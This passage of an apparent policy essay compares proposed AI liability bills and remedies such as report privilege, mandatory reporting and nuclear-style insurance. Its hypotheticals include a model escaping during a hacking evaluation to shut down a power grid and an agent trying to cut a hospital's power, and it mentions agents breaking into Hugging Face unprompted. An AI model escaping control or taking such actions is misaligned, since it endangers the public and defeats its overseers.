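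Critics mostly worry about innovation rather than safety collaboration. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because standards for AI are still forming. The ARCH Act partly avoids Frazier's objection about small developers by exempting them, but each state could still adopt a different version of the act.

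The Fulcrum summarizes a proposal for a national AI standard under which developers would not be responsible when other people misuse their tools. That would protect a developer if a criminal used its model to steal money. It would protect OpenAI less after the Hugging Face breach, because no outsider told the agents to break in.

### Immunity for companies that publish

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, takes the opposite approach to catastrophes of about the same size. If a frontier model contributed to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, its developer would not be liable as long as it had published a safety plan and a transparency report. The developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in spring 2026, and Anthropic opposed it.

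The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers professionals who use AI to serve clients. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI system that misreads a scan. The developer would be immune from the patient's suit if it had published how the model works and how it is supposed to behave, and had told doctors about the model's known weaknesses. The doctor would remain responsible for checking the answer. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the model fails, so the immunity depends partly on disclosure.

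Supporters argue that this exchange gives the public information it wouldn't otherwise get and makes developers' costs more predictable. A doctor is also better placed than the developer to notice that an answer doesn't fit the patient. The argument about doctors is much weaker when applied to the Illinois bill, because people killed in a catastrophe would have had no chance to check anything. An immune company would have to publish a safety plan, but its victims couldn't sue on the grounds that the plan was inadequate.

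### The same situations under three bills

| Situation | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign institute's test of a model causes a disaster | Developer liable, institute exempt | Developer liable if careless; institute liable if it misused the model without approval | Developer immune, institute not |
| One developer gives another a safety-trained model, which later causes a disaster | Both liable for the whole loss | Each liable for its own part | Each immune if it published and wasn't reckless |
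| A company reports a near miss | No liability without a catastrophe | Liability for any smaller harm | Ordinary law applies |
| An internal study finds a danger, and the model later causes a disaster | Developer liable whatever it knew | Study helps prove carelessness or failure to warn | Study may prove recklessness and end immunity |

The ARCH Act and the AI LEAD Act leave discovery unchanged. In all four situations, a victim's lawyer could demand the developer's copy of the report or study unless legal privilege covered it.

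### A foreign institute tests a model

Suppose a British government institute is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased American model. The model escapes and shuts down the power grid in a state that has adopted the ARCH Act. The developer would be liable for all the damage, even if the institute's poor security allowed the escape. Victims might sue the institute for negligence, but foreign government bodies are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts.

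The exemption therefore protects the institute but makes the developer pay for the institute's mistakes. Some suppliers of implant materials stayed in the market by making their customers promise to cover any legal costs. A developer couldn't ask an evaluator for the same promise, because the ARCH Act voids any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a frontier developer's losses under the Act. The developer might instead allow tests only on its own computers, or refuse access.

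An evaluator with more authority could lose its exemption, because the bill also treats anyone who controls a frontier developer as a frontier developer, if that control comes through day-to-day managerial authority over the evaluation or release of its models. An institute that only gives advice has no such authority, but one that can block releases might have it, which would put it in the position of lenders after the *Fleet Factors* ruling.

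The AI LEAD Act creates a different problem, because red-teaming is deliberate misuse. Under the bill, anyone who operates an AI system and intentionally misuses it is liable as its developer would be when the misuse causes harm. Using the system as the developer intends doesn't count as misuse, so an institute that the developer invited should be protected from this rule, but an uninvited researcher has no such defense. Even an invited institute might have to pay if the developer went bankrupt, because the bill lets victims collect from whoever operated the system when the developer can't pay.

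If the disaster happened in Europe, European law would usually apply. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses renewed calls for an AI liability law there, after the European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The people she interviewed were also concerned about harm during testing, before a model is on sale. A separate directive, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, makes software producers strictly liable when a defective product injures someone. It covers AI, but only products already on the market, so it might not apply to an unreleased model under test.

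### One developer builds on another's model

Suppose a developer, Alpha, trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and gives it to a competitor, Beta, which wants a safer starting point. Beta adds hacking skills, and the new model causes $20 billion of damage. Beta is 90% responsible but can pay only $5 billion. Under the ARCH Act, Alpha would have to pay the remaining $15 billion, although its share of the damage is $2 billion.

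Alpha could argue that its safety training had nothing to do with the hacking. But the chain of development expressly includes the company that trained the original model, and the ARCH Act has no exception for contributions that made a model safer. Alpha would take much less risk by giving Beta a written description of its training method, because that would add little to the new model's dangerous abilities. Strict liability might therefore stop developers from sharing models but not techniques.

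If Beta were a university, it would be exempt, and victims could collect under the Act only from Alpha. Alpha would have to pay for the mistakes of a partner that brought it no revenue, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the university adapting a model to diagnose rare diseases.

Alpha might face less liability if it published the model's weights than if it transferred the model privately to Beta. The ARCH Act makes a developer that publishes weights liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years. Neither limit applies to a private transfer. However, the chain of development also includes companies that publish weights, so a court might still hold Alpha liable after five years. Legislators could remove the difference by applying the same limits to private transfers.

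Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer isn't strictly liable for harm that comes solely from a substantial modification. But a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized it nor could reasonably have expected it. Alpha would have trouble using this defense because it gave Beta the model to build on. If a court treated Beta as the operator of Alpha's system, Alpha would at least avoid paying for Beta's part of the harm, since the bill makes a developer and an operator each liable only for the portion that its own conduct caused.

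Under the AI LEAD Act, a hospital doesn't become liable as a developer if it adds a filter that only makes a model safer, because that change isn't a substantial modification. None of the other bills seems to have a comparable rule.

### A company reports a near miss

If an agent tried to shut off a hospital's electricity but an engineer stopped it in time, the developer would owe nothing under the ARCH Act, because no catastrophe occurred. But if the developer reported the incident and a later model caused a catastrophe, the report would help victims show that the developer's models behave this way and that the developer knew it. Victims wouldn't need to prove knowledge for the strict liability claim, but proving it would strengthen a negligence claim and a request for punitive damages.

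Reporting may be much more expensive for a company near one of the ARCH Act's thresholds. Suppose a developer's chatbots have caused 99 deaths in a year, with damages of $5 million each, and families can prove negligence in one case in five. The developer expects to pay $99 million. If it finds one more death, it becomes strictly liable for all 100 and owes $500 million. It therefore has a financial incentive of about $400 million not to look for that death or tell anyone about it.

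A threshold is still useful because it keeps ordinary accidents under ordinary law. Legislators could reduce the jump by counting only deaths from a single event, or by making the developer strictly liable only for deaths above the threshold. Either change would make some victims' cases harder to prove.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a near miss that hurt nobody would also create no claim for damages. But the bill counts financial loss and severe emotional distress as harm, so few incidents involving strangers would be entirely free of legal risk. A report would affect the developer's duty to warn customers. Victims who sue over a missing warning would have to prove that the developer knew about the danger, or should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. A report can prove that the developer knew about a flaw when it released later models, but not that it knew before the incident.

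The Illinois bill would not apply to a near miss. If the developer reported one, changed nothing and later had a catastrophe of the same kind, victims would cite the report as evidence of recklessness. The RISE Act would do more to encourage disclosure, though only where professionals use the model. Under it, a developer that discovered an important new failure would have to publish it or risk losing its immunity.

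### An internal study finds a danger

Suppose a developer's researchers find before release that a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Their managers release it with a filter they think will work, but the filter fails. Under the ARCH Act, the developer pays for the resulting deaths whether or not anyone ran the study, so in principle running the study doesn't add to its liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues hoped strict liability would have this advantage.

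The ARCH Act has less of this advantage for models with published weights. The developer of such a model is liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm, so a study that predicted the harm would be strong evidence for the victims. A developer planning to publish its weights would therefore have more reason to avoid such a study than one that keeps them private.

The Illinois bill would probably discourage studies more than the ARCH Act. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer that never studied the virus problem could say it didn't know and keep its immunity, while one that ran the study and released the model anyway might have to pay for everything. This would matter less if the published safety plan had to include tests for biological dangers, because a company couldn't easily skip tests it had promised to run.

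The AI LEAD Act falls between the two. Victims could use a study's recommendation of a safer design to help prove that one was available, which is often the hardest part of a defective-design case. Lawyers worry about recommendations in breach reports for the same reason. But the bill defines "design" to include testing and auditing, so a developer could also be liable for carelessly skipping the study. Not knowing about a danger would be no defense if the developer should have foreseen it from what scientists knew at the time.

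### Comparing the remedies

These bills could be combined with protections from other fields, but each protection weakens the deterrent effect of damages.

| Remedy | What it protects or encourages | Deterrence it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting collaborators | Outside testing and research | Collaborators' reason to be careful |
| Barring reports as evidence | Written investigations | Some, if victims can't prove their case otherwise |
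| Cutting penalties for reporters | Reports to the government | Little, if victims still receive damages |
| Full immunity | Everything it covers | Most of the deterrence from lawsuits |
| Mandatory reporting | Reports of known incidents | None, but companies may search less |
| Insurance with capped liability | Joint work and warnings | Deterrence of losses above the cap |

The ARCH Act already exempts most collaborators, and victims lose little because careless collaborators remain liable for negligence. The developers that work with these collaborators need reassurance more than the collaborators do. One option is to exempt frontier developers that contribute only safety work to another company's model, with language like the AI LEAD Act's rule for changes that only reduce risk. But courts would struggle to decide which contributions qualify. For example, training a model to follow instructions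 makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it more useful to a criminal.

A legislature could instead have the public pay part of the damages when a test that a government requested causes an accident, though none of the bills offers this. Victims would still be compensated, but the developer and the institute would both have less reason to prevent accidents, so the government would need to set security rules for the tests.

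A ban on using reports in court harms victims less than it appears to, because many hacked companies already avoid writing them. Victims lose evidence only when the company would have written a report even without the ban. The ban should cover the analysis but not logs, test results or other underlying facts. Legislators could add it to the ARCH Act fairly easily, because victims of a catastrophe would not need to prove carelessness. They would still need the logs to prove that the model caused the harm.

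Reducing fines under the ARCH Act would do little for a developer. The attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the smallest property loss that counts as a catastrophe. The reduction could be larger when critical infrastructure fails, because the bill does not cap fines in those cases. An exemption from punitive damages would be a stronger reward for prompt reporting, and it would not reduce victims' compensation.

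Mandatory reporting keeps all the deterrence of liability but depends on companies finding incidents. A draft law from June 2026, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), would combine incident reports with outside audits and whistleblower protections. Auditors might find problems that a developer had chosen not to look for, and engineers could report dangers with less fear of losing their jobs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Companies would then be less likely to lose evidence, as OpenAI did with about 10% of its agents' logs. Neither proposal makes a report less useful to plaintiffs, so both would work better with a ban on using the report itself in court.

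### Insurance, as in nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined liability with insurance for American nuclear plants. The owner of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. In a serious accident, the plant's operator can't avoid paying by showing that it was careful. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so they have less reason to refuse to work with a plant.

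An AI version could cover outside evaluators and companies that share models. It would remove much of the fear behind Alpha's decision, since Beta's victims would collect from the insurance first. But a developer would ignore losses above the cap. That matters less for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer anyway, though victims would still need the government to pay the rest.

Some proposals would use insurance without capping liability. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers can't cover. This keeps more deterrence than the nuclear model, but also more of the reasons not to share safety information.

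*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Suppose six developers split every loss equally, and one has a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $12 billion of damage. Each of the other five would have an expected loss of $20 million from that flaw, so any that knew how to fix it would have a good reason to share the fix.

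However, the developer with the flaw would also expect to pay only $20 million, instead of the $120 million it would expect to pay alone, so it would have much less reason to find the flaw. The insurer could correct this by charging riskier members more, but only if its reviewers could see their test results and incident records. Members would have to trust competitors with those records, and a court would have to shield them from plaintiffs. Antitrust law could also be a problem if the shared standards slowed down the members' products.
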